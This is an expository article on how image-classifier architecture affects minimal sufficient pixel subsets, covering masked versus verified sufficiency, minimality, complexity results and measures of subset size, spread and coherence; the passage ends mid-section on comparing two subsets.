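# How network architecture affects the size and coherence of minimal sufficient pixel sets in image classifiers

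## Image classifiers, their architectures and explanations by pixels

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic. The constants in this arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. Even a small network has thousands of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the network classified one handwritten digit as a 4 and another as a 9.

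One way to explain a classifier's decision is to find the part of the image it depends on. A minimal sufficient subset is a set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to keep its decision when the rest of the image is hidden, but is no longer enough if any pixel is removed. Researchers have computed these subsets for several kinds of network and found that their size and shape vary with the architecture, which is how a network's layers are connected. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images through most of the 2010s, need fewer pixels than simpler networks for handwritten digits but can need more for traffic signs.

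### From pixels to a decision

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The classifier passes these numbers through its layers, and the last layer produces one score for each class. These scores, called logits, can take any value, positive or negative. The classifier's decision is the class with the largest logit.

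Logits are not probabilities, so most classifiers convert them with a function named softmax. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Here $o_j$ is the logit of class *j* and $p_j$ is its probability. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a small picture gets logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Softmax always preserves the order of the classes, but the confidence depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all three logits raises the probability of chicken to 0.90 without changing the decision.

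This matters when deciding whether a classifier "keeps its decision" after losing most of the image. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) counts an image of a digit as decided only if the probability of the class is at least 0.7. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) takes the class with the largest logit, however small its lead. The chicken picture would pass the largest-logit test but narrowly miss the 0.7 threshold. A network with generally larger logits may also reach such a threshold with fewer pixels than another network that ranks the classes the same way.

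### Fully connected and convolutional layers

Carter and colleagues trained two networks on the same 28×28 images of handwritten digits, and their first layers make a convenient example.

One of the two is a fully connected network, also known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It flattens the image into a list of 784 numbers, which it passes to a first layer of 250 units. Each unit multiplies each pixel by a separate weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The layer therefore has 784 × 250 = 196,000 weights. It has no information about which pixels are neighbours. If the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, a fully connected network would learn to classify the digits about as well, even though people could no longer read them.

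The other is a convolutional network (CNN). Its first layer has 32 filters, each a 3×3 grid of nine weights. A filter slides across the image one pixel at a time. At each position, it multiplies each of the nine pixels beneath it by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. A filter *k* pixels wide fits into a row of *i* pixels in *i* − *k* + 1 positions (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*), so each filter produces a 26×26 grid of responses, called a feature map. The whole layer has 32 × 9 = 288 weights and outputs 21,632 numbers. A fully connected layer with that many outputs would need almost 17 million weights.

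Two restrictions, weight sharing and locality, produce this reduction in weights. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* explains them separately, using a row of eight numbers that feeds eight units. A fully connected layer has 64 weights. With weight sharing, the layer must respond to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern sits, so each weight can depend only on the offset between a unit and an input. This leaves 15 weights, one for each offset from −7 to +7. Adding locality limits each unit to its own position and one neighbour on either side, which leaves three weights.

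Locality limits how far apart two pixels can be and still feed into the same unit. Weight sharing alone would still let a unit combine inputs from opposite ends of the row.

That limit is looser in deeper layers. The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can influence it. In the first convolutional layer, it is a 3×3 patch. *Machine learning in acoustics* (2019) gives its width after *D* layers of filters *K* pixels wide as *D*(*K* − 1) + 1 pixels, so a unit in the second layer of this network has a 5×5 receptive field.

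Pooling widens the receptive field further. A pooling layer replaces each small block of a feature map with a single number. The most common version, max pooling over 2×2 blocks, keeps the largest of the four values and halves the map's width and height. It has no weights to learn, as *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) notes. It makes the network tolerant of small shifts, since a strong response produces the same output wherever it falls in its block. In the digit network, pooling shrinks the maps of the second layer from 24×24 to 12×12, and each remaining number depends on a 6×6 patch, or 36 of the 784 pixels.

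The next layer is fully connected, so processing is no longer local. Each of its 128 units takes as input all 9,216 values left after pooling (64 maps of 12×12). Many convolutional networks end this way. Their class scores can therefore depend on every pixel in the image, as an MLP's can, and their design allows decisions that rest on widely scattered pixels. Any tendency to rely on compact evidence must come from how the early layers summarise the patches and from what the network learns in training.

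The convolutional network is larger than the MLP, with about 1.2 million weights compared with 261,000. About 98% of its weights are in the fully connected layer that follows pooling.

A vision transformer, the main newer alternative, cuts the image into a grid of square patches, often 16×16 pixels each, and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then exchange information between patches through an operation called attention, which can link any two patches from the first layer on.

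### Four benchmarks

Research on sufficient subsets relies on a few public image collections.

| Benchmark | Images | Usual input size | Pixels | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28×28 | 784 | 10 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, colour | 32×32 | 1,024 | 10 (of 43) |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour | 32×32 | 1,024 | 10 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects, colour | 224×224 | 50,176 | 1,000 |

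MNIST differs from the other datasets because most of each image is empty. Graham (2014), in *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks*, reports that the average digit has 150 non-zero pixels, about a fifth of the image. A subset of 150 pixels is therefore as large as an entire average digit. Hiding pixels by setting them to zero leaves the other four fifths or so of the image unchanged, because those pixels are already zero.

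GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, holds more than 50,000 photographs of road signs in 43 classes. According to its publisher, the Institut für Neuroinformatik, the images range from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels and include a border of about 10% around each sign, so every picture shows some background. The literature on sufficient subsets mostly uses a reduced version. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 32×32 images and keeps only the ten most frequent signs to get more accurate networks.

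CIFAR-10 has the same image size and number of classes, but its 60,000 pictures show aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks in varied poses and settings. ImageNet is far larger, with more than 14 million images in the full database. Researchers usually train and test classifiers on the version from an annual contest, which has 1,000 classes. Its photographs vary in size and are commonly cropped to 224×224 pixels, 64 times the area of an MNIST digit.

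De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban still use the three small collections because proving that a subset is sufficient, rather than just trying it out, can take a lot of computation. The proof requires a verifier, a program that reasons about every permitted change to the other pixels, and its running time can grow exponentially in the worst case. Many of the networks are small for the same reason. The fully connected ones that Wu and colleagues trained have two hidden layers of ten units each.

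### Maps of scores and subsets of pixels

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which scores every pixel by its influence on the decision. Software usually displays these scores as a heat map over the picture. Gradient-based maps measure how much the class score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, while perturbation maps measure how far the class score drops when that pixel alone is hidden.

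A map of this kind ranks the pixels but does not separate those the decision requires from the rest. A subset of pixels makes that separation, and anyone can test it by hiding everything outside the subset and checking whether the decision stays the same.

Perturbation maps and searches for sufficient subsets can give completely different explanations of the same classification. Consider an imaginary classifier whose score for "4" is the larger of two numbers, one computed from the left stroke and one from the right. If both strokes match equally well, hiding any single pixel leaves the score unchanged, because the other stroke still produces it. A perturbation map is then zero everywhere, while a search for sufficient subsets returns both strokes, since each is enough on its own. Carter and colleagues show that their search procedure recovers the separate patterns for functions of roughly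 this form.

They also measured the gap on real data, using a network that rated beer reviews, with words in place of pixels. They ranked the words of each review by attribution score and added them from the top until those words alone preserved the network's prediction. The median set was 7.7% of the review with integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and 7.2% with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. With their direct search for a subset, it was 3.9%. When they kept only as many top-ranked words as their own subsets contained, those words often failed to preserve the prediction. The words with the highest individual scores evidently don't form a compact set that preserves the prediction, and there is no obvious reason why pixels would be different.

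A map can still be a useful starting point for a subset. Wu and colleagues compute a sensitivity score for every pixel and sort the pixels from least to most sensitive. They then check in that order whether each pixel can join the group that is free to vary without any risk of changing the decision. Pixels that fail the check stay in the subset. The result depends on the order, so a different map can lead to a different subset for the same network and image.

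Subsets have a clear advantage for comparing architectures, because a search that only hides pixels and observes the output works the same way on an MLP, a convolutional network or a vision transformer. Carter and colleagues object that many gradient-based maps depend on how a network is built and how its inputs are scaled, as well as on the function it has learned. If two networks' maps differ, part of the difference may therefore come from the mapping method. However, the search requires the network to classify mostly hidden images, unlike those in its training data, and architectures may differ in how they respond to such images.

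Accuracy alone doesn't show which pixels a network relies on. On MNIST test images, the convolutional network of Carter and colleagues is right 99.1% of the time and their MLP 98.3%. The pairs that Wu and colleagues trained differ more in accuracy, with the convolutional network ahead by 96.29% to 93.76% on MNIST and by 90.32% to 85.93% on traffic signs, so a difference in the pixels they rely on could partly reflect that gap. Carter and colleagues' pair is therefore better suited to testing whether two networks that are about equally accurate need the same pixels.

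## When a set of pixels is sufficient and when it is minimal

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a pixel means changing its value. Whether a set of pixels is sufficient therefore depends on the values the other pixels may take. Most of the literature uses one of two definitions of sufficiency, which can give very different subsets for the same network and image.

### Masked and verified sufficiency

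Let *x* be an image, *S* a set of its pixels and $\bar{S}$ the remaining pixels. The composite image $(x_S; z_{\bar{S}})$ takes its values from *x* inside *S* and from another image *z* outside it. The classifier *f* gives each class *j* a score $f_j$.

Masked sufficiency uses a single image *z*, the baseline, which is typically all black or the average of the dataset. The set *S* is sufficient if filling in the rest from the baseline leaves the top class unchanged:

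$$\arg\max_j f_j(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = \arg\max_j f_j(x)$$

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) calls a set of pixels a baseline sufficient reason if the network still predicts the same class when all other pixels are set to fixed baseline values. Checking this takes one run of the network.

Verified sufficiency allows a whole range of images. Every pixel outside *S* may move by up to ε from its original value, and the class must survive all combinations of such changes:

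$$\forall z \text{ with } |z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i \in \bar{S}: \quad \arg\max_j f_j(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = \arg\max_j f_j(x)$$

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies essentially this definition to classifiers, but also allows other ways of measuring the change. The range contains infinitely many images, so test runs cannot establish sufficiency, and a verification tool has to prove it.

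The rest of the image has a different role in each definition. For a verified subset, if brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, a white pixel outside *S* stays between 0.95 and 1, so the network still receives nearly the whole picture. A verified subset is therefore the part that must stay fixed for the decision to be safe from small changes everywhere else, rather than a fragment that is enough by itself.

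The definitions treat the empty set differently. Under verified sufficiency, the empty set is sufficient if no change of up to ε anywhere in the image can alter the class. Wu and colleagues note that in this case only a larger ε gives a meaningful explanation. Under masking, the empty set is sufficient only if the network puts the baseline alone in the same class as the image. When ε is 1, the range covers every possible image, including baselines, so verified sufficiency implies masked sufficiency. For smaller ε, neither implies the other.

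In a probabilistic version, the other pixels take random values from some distribution, and the set is sufficient if the predicted class stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance.

Whether a set of pixels counts as sufficient under masking can depend heavily on the baseline, the value that replaces the hidden pixels. Carter and colleagues replace each hidden pixel with its average value over the dataset. They found that zeros affect predictions more than averages do, and concluded that a zero mask adds unwanted information. Filling pixels with random draws from the data changed predictions about as much as averages did, but it is slower and gives a different answer on each run. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) uses zeros on ImageNet but inserts them after preprocessing, so a zero pixel is not necessarily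 black. If the preprocessing subtracts an average colour, a zero pixel has that average colour.

A network also assigns a class to the baseline image. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, accept that the empty set is therefore the only explanation for an image of that class. Under a top-class rule, every network has one class that needs no pixels, because some class always ranks highest, even for a blank image. This class can differ between two networks, which affects any comparison of their subsets on images of that class.

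### The top class or a probability threshold

For a class *c* and a threshold τ, the probability test that Carter and colleagues use instead of the top class is:

$$f_c(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) \ge \tau$$

Probabilities sum to 1, so any subset that passes their 0.7 threshold for digits would also pass the top-class test. With a thousand classes, a subset can pass the top-class test with a much lower probability. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph that ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, classifies as "washbasin" with a probability of 0.6. A very small subset of the pixels keeps "washbasin" as the top class, but at only 0.04.

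They deal with such cases by defining a δ-confident explanation as one whose probability is at least δ times that of the original image. Here δ is a required share of the original confidence, not the tolerance above. A relative threshold alone can be low enough for another class to score higher, which is one reason ImageNet researchers disagree about thresholds.

### A black pixel beside a 1

A handwritten 1 on a black background has a black pixel just to the left of the top of the stroke. A white bar there would make the digit look like a 7.

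With a black baseline, a black pixel can never be in a minimal subset, because masking leaves it unchanged and any sufficient set that contains it is also sufficient without it. This argument fails with the average baseline of Carter and colleagues. Many digits have ink near the middle of the image, so masking turns black pixels there grey, and restoring one to black gives the network the information that there is no ink at that point.

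Under verified sufficiency, the pixel may belong in the subset even though it is black. If it is left free, it can brighten by up to ε, and so can its free neighbours. If some combination of these changes makes the network output 7, the pixel may have to stay fixed. With a small ε no single pixel becomes white, so a switch to 7 would come from many faint changes adding up.

Wu and colleagues give an example using a handwritten 2 and a fully connected network. The verified subset of pixels includes part of the white stroke and some of the empty background. They suggest that black pixels on the left and in the middle rule out a 0 or a 3, while white pixels at the bottom rule out a 7. This is plausible, but the altered digits they draw to support it are illustrations, not images the verifier found.

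Some classifications depend almost entirely on the absence of a feature. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) discusses a classifier that labels brain scans "tumour" or "no tumour". An explanation of "no tumour" would have to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that make a tumour there improbable. Masking a digit with black cannot capture this kind of evidence.

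The definition also limits how large a subset can be. With a black baseline, a minimal masked subset cannot be larger than the digit, which fills about a fifth of an average MNIST image, while a verified subset can contain all 784 pixels. Comparing the size of a masked subset from one study with that of a verified subset from another therefore makes little sense.

### Minimal is not minimum

A sufficient subset is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. It is minimum if no sufficient subset anywhere in the image has fewer pixels. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) call these properties "subset-minimal" and "cardinally minimal" in *Unifying Formal Explanations*.

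A three-pixel image can show the difference between a sufficient set and a minimal one. Its pixels, *a*, *b* and *c*, are each black or white, and the classifier outputs "yes" if *a* is white or if *b* and *c* are both white. The image to explain is all white, and ε is large enough for a free pixel to take either colour.

The set {*a*} is verified sufficient because the answer is "yes" whatever the values of *b* and *c*. The set {*b*, *c*} is also verified sufficient. Neither {*b*} nor {*c*} is sufficient alone, since the other two pixels could both be black. Both {*a*} and {*b*, *c*} are therefore minimal, but only {*a*} is minimum because it has fewer pixels.

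A search that frees one pixel at a time can end at either set, depending only on the order in which it tries the pixels. If it tries to free *a* first, it succeeds, because *b* and *c* still guarantee the answer. It can then free neither *b* nor *c*, so it stops at {*b*, *c*}. If it frees *c* first, it can free *b* as well, and it stops at {*a*}, which is half the size.

An "optimal" explanation in the verification literature is minimal in this sense, but not necessarily minimum. Wu and colleagues make this distinction in their 2024 paper and add that finding a minimum subset would mean searching through an exponential number of minimal ones. They instead use a heuristic to choose a search order that tends to give small subsets. When two networks get verified subsets of different sizes, part of the difference may be due to how well the heuristic worked on each.

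### When adding pixels breaks the decision

A definition of sufficiency is monotone if adding more of the original image to a sufficient subset always keeps it sufficient. Verified sufficiency is monotone, but masked sufficiency is not.

Under verified sufficiency, any set *T* that contains a sufficient set *S* is also sufficient. Fixing more pixels leaves fewer free to vary, so every image allowed when *T* is fixed is also allowed when *S* is fixed. All the images allowed under *S* keep the class, so all those allowed under *T* do too. In the three-pixel classifier above, for example, adding any pixel to {*a*} or {*b*, *c*} gives another sufficient set.

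Masked sufficiency does not guarantee this, because the composites for *S* and *T* are different images. Suppose another classifier takes three black-or-white pixels and outputs "odd" or "even" according to the number of white ones. The image is again all white, so its class is "odd", and the baseline is black.

| Pixels kept | White pixels after masking | Class | Masked sufficient | Verified sufficient |
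|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | even | no | no |
| Any one | 1 | odd | yes | no |
| Any two | 2 | even | no | no |
| All three | 3 | odd | yes | yes |

One pixel is sufficient under masking, but adding a second changes the decision. Under verified sufficiency, only the whole image is sufficient, because any pixel left free could turn black and change the count.

Adding pixels to a sufficient set can change the class that a real network predicts. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that ResNet50 classifies as a ladybird. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the class to "eft", a young newt, even though the network classifies the full photograph as a ladybird.

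Many methods stop when no single pixel can be removed. For verified subsets, monotonicity guarantees that the resulting set *S* is minimal. If some smaller set inside *S* were sufficient, it would lack at least one pixel *i* of *S*, so it would also lie inside *S* without *i*. By monotonicity, *S* without *i* would then be sufficient, and the method could have removed *i*. One pass over the image is enough, because a pixel that could not be freed early on cannot be freed later, when more of the other pixels are free to vary.

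Under masking, the guarantee is much weaker. In the odd-or-even example, the whole three-pixel image passes the single-pixel test, because removing any one pixel changes the class to "even", but one pixel alone is also sufficient. Carter and colleagues prove that no single pixel can be removed from their subsets, and that each is the smallest sufficient set among those their backward search examined. The search continues past the first failure, so it would find the one-pixel subset in this example. For a real image, it examines only a tiny share of the possible sets and may miss a smaller sufficient one. ReX, the tool of Chockler and colleagues, adds pixels in order of estimated importance until the original class returns. Its subsets are sufficient but only approximately minimal, and a pixel added early may turn out to be unnecessary.

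Probabilistic sufficiency has the same weakness. Bassan and colleagues (2026) prove that greedy removal does not always reach a minimal subset for an individual input. It does reach one when the probability of keeping the class is averaged over all inputs, because the average is monotone. But the result is a single set of pixel positions for the entire dataset, which is of little use for explaining how a particular image of a 4 was classified.

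Verified subsets are sufficient, but in practice they may not be minimal. A verifier can prove that a change is harmless, find a counterexample or run out of time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban point out that the standard procedure keeps a pixel in the subset after a time-out, even though no one has shown that it is needed. A network that is harder to verify can therefore have larger subsets for reasons unrelated to the pixels it relies on, which is a serious concern when comparing architectures.

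### Abductive and causal explanations

Both kinds of sufficiency have earlier counterparts. In logic-based research on explanation, an abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision regardless of the values of all other features. This is a minimal verified subset with no limit on ε.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the theory of actual causality to define what caused a particular event. Chockler and colleagues apply it to masked images by treating each pixel as a switch that is on when the pixel has its original value and off when it has the baseline value. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that restores the original class when they are on and all the others are off.

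In the general theory, an explanation holds relative to a set of contexts, the situations in which it has to work. Some part of the explanation must also belong to an actual cause of the outcome. Chockler and Halpern prove that this necessity condition follows from the others if the pixels do not influence one another and some setting of them changes the outcome. In that case, only sufficiency and minimality need to be checked.

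Kelly and Chockler connect the two traditions with the multi-context explanation, a minimal set of pixels that preserves the class in every context on a given list. They prove that if the list contains every possible image, multi-context explanations are the same as abductive explanations. The definitions therefore differ only in which contexts they include. Masked sufficiency uses only the baseline, verified sufficiency uses every image within ε of the original, and abductive explanations use every possible image.

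A multi-context explanation whose list includes the baseline is therefore also sufficient under masking, so it contains a minimal masked subset. Kelly and Chockler state the reverse, that the masked explanation contains the multi-context one, but the odd-or-even classifier is a counterexample because its only abductive explanation has three pixels and its minimal masked subsets have one pixel each.

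### How hard the subsets are to find

Complexity theory sorts these problems by how the worst-case work grows with the size of the input. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, and computer scientists generally believe no fast method solves every case of one.

| Question | Masked sufficiency | Verified sufficiency |
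|---|---|---|
| Is this subset sufficient? | One run of the network | coNP-complete |
| Is it also minimal? | coNP-complete | One more proof attempt per pixel |
| Does some sufficient subset have at most *k* pixels? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

When sufficiency is tested by masking, checking it takes little computation, but checking minimality takes a lot. With verified sufficiency, nearly all the difficulty is in proving that a set is sufficient, and monotonicity keeps the extra computation for minimality modest.

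In the journal version of *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, published in June 2026, Chockler and colleagues prove that computing a masked explanation for an image is coNP-complete. This corrects an earlier report by Kelly and colleagues that the problem is DP-complete. DP is a class of problems that combine an NP condition with a coNP condition, and Halpern had shown that deciding whether something is an actual cause is DP-complete in general. Halpern's proof needs variables that influence one another, but masked pixels do not influence one another. A single run of the network checks whether a set of pixels is sufficient, so the only hard part is checking that the set is minimal, which one smaller sufficient subset would disprove.

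Kelly and Chockler extend that result to multi-context and abductive explanations, but their proof assumes that a smaller subset can be checked quickly in all contexts. This is reasonable when the contexts are a short list of masks, but not when they include every possible image. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that this check alone is coNP-complete for a multilayer perceptron. DP still seems to be the natural class for abductive explanations, because sufficiency is a coNP condition and having a counterexample for every pixel in the set is an NP condition.

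Finding a minimum sufficient subset is harder still. Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether a multilayer perceptron has a sufficient subset of at most *k* features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is a subset, and the responses are all the ways of filling in the other features. The problem is easy for a perceptron, a network with no hidden layers, because each feature adds a separate amount to the score. A program can rank the features by how far changing each one could lower the score, then add them to the subset from the top until it is sufficient.

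Their proofs cover only inputs of zeros and ones, and the 2025 paper by Bassan and colleagues extends the hardness results to continuous values. It also shows that even approximating the minimum is hard. For masked subsets of an image with *n* pixels, guaranteeing a size within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the minimum is NP-hard for any small positive ϵ, while returning the whole image already guarantees a factor of *n*.

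These are worst-case results for whole families of networks. They explain why every practical method settles for minimal or nearly minimal subsets, but they do not predict whether a particular convolutional network is harder to analyse than a particular MLP.

### Many subsets for one image

Photographs usually contain more evidence than a classifier needs. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a cat, which a network might recognise from the ears and nose, from the tail and hind paws, or from the front paws and fur. Each combination would be a complete explanation.

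Even a simple rule can have a huge number of minimal subsets. Suppose a classifier outputs "stroke" when at least 10 pixels are white, and the image has 20 white pixels. With a black baseline, any 10 of them form a minimal subset, which gives 184,756 subsets of the same size. Some would be solid blocks and others would be scattered dots, even though the classifier's output doesn't depend on where the white pixels are.

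To keep the number manageable, Carter and colleagues collect only subsets that do not overlap. They find one, mask it, and search the remaining pixels for another, repeating this until those pixels no longer produce the classifier's decision. In the example, this would return two of the 184,756 subsets. Kelly and colleagues take only the subset whose pixels ReX ranks highest in each image.

The choice affects shape as well as size. Chockler and colleagues ran ReX on a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, again using ResNet50, and extracted two explanations. One is a connected region around the rear tyre. The other is in separate pieces, because the front tyre is not enough without a small rectangle from the rear one. Both come from the same network and image, so the architecture alone can't determine whether a single subset is connected. Comparing architectures requires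 many images and the same search for every network, and even then the search may favour one kind of shape.

### The objection that masked images are unnatural

Masked images look like nothing in the training data, so the network's output for them may reflect how it responds to strange inputs more than why it classified the original as it did. Bassan and colleagues (2025) warn that this can make a subset look sufficient when it is not, or the reverse, and that searching for the smallest subset may worsen the problem. A search that tries thousands of masked images and keeps the smallest successful subset has many chances to find one that succeeded by accident.

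Kelly and colleagues concede that virtually every image ReX creates is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. But they say that the networks still classify these images sensibly, and that the subsets almost always lie within or overlap the outline that people drew around the object. This is decent evidence that a subset's location is meaningful, but weaker evidence about its size. They suggest that size is a good indicator of how robust a network is to this type of masking. If so, subset sizes could differ between two architectures because one tolerates blank regions better, even if both use the same evidence on normal images.

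Chockler and colleagues offer a more principled defence, arguing that covering part of an image doesn't change the other pixels, just as a person standing in front of a bus doesn't change the visible parts of the bus. They built a test set by placing coloured patches over ImageNet photographs, and they regard the results as valid images. The argument works well for moderate occlusion, but their explanations average between 3% and 5% of the image, and few photographs show an object with more than nine tenths of the scene blocked out.

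Verified sufficiency with a small ε largely avoids the problem, because every image checked is close to the original. However, the rest of the picture stays visible, so the result does not show what the network could do with the subset alone. With a large ε, the problem returns in a different form, because the verifier may reject a subset over a pattern of noise that no camera would produce. Chockler and colleagues similarly object to requiring a subset to work for all values of the other pixels, which they say gives much less intuitive explanations of images.

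Another option is to make masked images part of the training data. Earlier work in language processing hid arbitrary words during training, which left open which words to hide and how many. Bassan and colleagues instead train a network to choose the subset itself. Besides the class scores, it outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pixels above a cut-off form the subset. The network then runs a second time with the other pixels masked. Training minimises a sum of three penalties:

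$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalises wrong classifications, the second penalises a change of class after masking, and the third penalises large subsets. The constants λ and ξ set the balance between them. In the experiments, the networks produced small subsets that usually preserved the class, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training. Training this way exposes the network to masked images, but it also changes the network, so the subsets explain a model trained to classify from few pixels. They may differ from those of an ordinary network with the same architecture.

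## Measuring size, spread and coherence

Two subsets with the same number of pixels can look very different. Nine pixels might form a solid 3×3 block or be scattered as separate dots over most of a digit. Telling such subsets apart requires measuring spread and coherence as well as size. Size is the number of pixels, spread is how far apart they lie, and coherence is the degree to which they form connected pieces.

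Some researchers define "coherence" differently. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) measures it as the overlap between an explanation and a map of where the object is. A few dots on the dog in a photograph would score well on this measure even if no two of them touched.

### Size in pixels, ink and patches

A pixel count is enough to compare set sizes when every network takes images of the same resolution. If one network takes a photograph at 224×224 pixels and another at 448×448, the same region of the photograph has four times as many pixels in the second version. Kelly and colleagues compare networks with different input sizes, so they divide the pixel count by the number of pixels in the whole image.

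Measuring subsets as a share of the whole image makes them look smaller than they are on MNIST, because most of the image is empty. Graham reports 150 non-zero pixels in an average digit, so a subset of 15 pixels is 10% of the digit but 1.9% of the image. In *SSplain*, Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025) limit their explanations of MNIST digits to 25% of the non-zero pixels, which is about 38 pixels for an average digit and just under 5% of the image. They also track the share of the total brightness that a subset keeps, so a faint pixel at the edge of a stroke counts for less than a bright one in the middle.

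The share of ink makes sense only for subsets that lie entirely within the ink. Verified subsets can include background pixels, so counting ink and background pixels separately is clearer.

Some tools search over patches instead of pixels. Structured Attention Graphs (SAG) divides the image into a fixed grid and looks for small combinations of patches that preserve the classification. Kelly and colleagues point out that the result is minimal only as a combination of patches, because each patch may contain many pixels that the network doesn't need.

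A patch count depends on both the number of pixels a network needs and how spread out they are, so it can rank two networks in the wrong order by size. Suppose each patch has 256 pixels. One network needs 200 particular pixels, all in the same patch, while another needs only five, each in a different patch. A patch search returns one patch for the first network and five for the second. Multiplying by the pixels in each patch gives 256 and 1,280, so the second network's subset still looks five times as large, although that network needs only a fortieth as many pixels.

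### Distances and connected pieces

The simplest measure of spread is the mean pairwise distance. For a subset of *n* pixels at positions $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is the average straight-line distance over all pairs:

$$\bar{d}(S) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert$$

The most direct measure of coherence is the number of connected components, or separate pieces, in the subset. The count depends on which pixels count as neighbours. Nine pixels along a diagonal are nine pieces if neighbours must share an edge, but one piece if touching at a corner is enough. The second rule suits handwriting better because many strokes are slanted.

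Another measure, total variation, adds up the differences between adjacent pixels of a mask *m*, which is 1 for pixels in the subset and 0 elsewhere:

$$TV(m) = \sum_{p \sim q} |m_p - m_q|$$

Here $p \sim q$ means that pixels *p* and *q* share an edge, and each such pair counts once. For a mask of ones and zeros, the sum is the total length of the boundary between kept and hidden pixels. The table gives these measures for four nine-pixel subsets placed away from the edges of a 28×28 image.

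| Nine-pixel subset | Mean pairwise distance | Connected components | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 block | 1.63 | 1 | 12 |
| Straight row | 3.33 | 1 | 20 |
| 3×3 grid, spacing 2 | 3.27 | 9 | 36 |
| 3×3 grid, spacing 8 | 13.1 | 9 | 36 |

None of the three properties, size, spread and coherence, determines another. All four subsets have the same size, about 1.1% of the image, so size does not distinguish the block from the widest grid. The row and the grid with spacing 2 have nearly the same spread, but the row is one piece and the grid is nine. The two grids have the same number of pieces and the same total variation, but the wider one is four times as spread out.

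Total variation penalises thin shapes as well as separate pieces. The row and the block are both fully connected, but the row has a higher total variation because it is thin. A method that minimises total variation is therefore biased towards blobs over strokes, which is a drawback when the images show handwriting.

Mean pairwise distance and total variation also tend to grow with subset size. A solid 10×10 block has a mean pairwise distance of 5.2 and a total variation of 40, which is higher than the total variation of nine isolated dots. Comparing raw values is therefore misleading when two networks need different numbers of pixels. It is better to compare each subset with random subsets of the same size. Random pixels in a 28×28 image are about 14.6 pixels apart on average, so the grid with spacing 8 is nearly as spread out as a random choice. For digits, if the subsets are drawn from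 the ink, the random pixels should be too, because ink is already connected.

Counting components gives stray pixels too much influence. A subset with 97 connected pixels and three isolated ones has four components, although it is almost entirely connected. The share of pixels in the largest component, 97% here, is a useful second measure.

Sunger and colleagues use a measure of this type on images of blood vessels in the retina. They divide the size of the largest connected component among the kept pixels by the size of the largest component in the full image. But their rule links adjacent pixels that have *different* values, so a single black pixel can join the white pixels on either side of it. Under this rule, the grid with spacing 2 would be one piece instead of nine.

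### Comparing two subsets

Two networks can need subsets of the same size and shape in different parts of an image. The Dice coefficient measures how much two subsets *A* and *B* overlap:

$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

It is 1 for identical subsets and 0 for subsets with no pixels in common. The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart they are. For each pixel in either subset, find the distance to the nearest pixel of the other subset, then take the largest of these distances:

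$$H(A,B) = \max\left\{ \max_{a \in A} \min_{b \in B} \lVert a-b \rVert,\; \max_{b \in B} \min_{a \in A} \lVert a-b \rVert \right\}$$

Kelly and colleagues use both to compare networks on ImageNet. Carter and colleagues use the energy distance instead, to group similar subsets of digits into clusters:

$$D(A,B) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y \rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X' \rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y' \rVert$$

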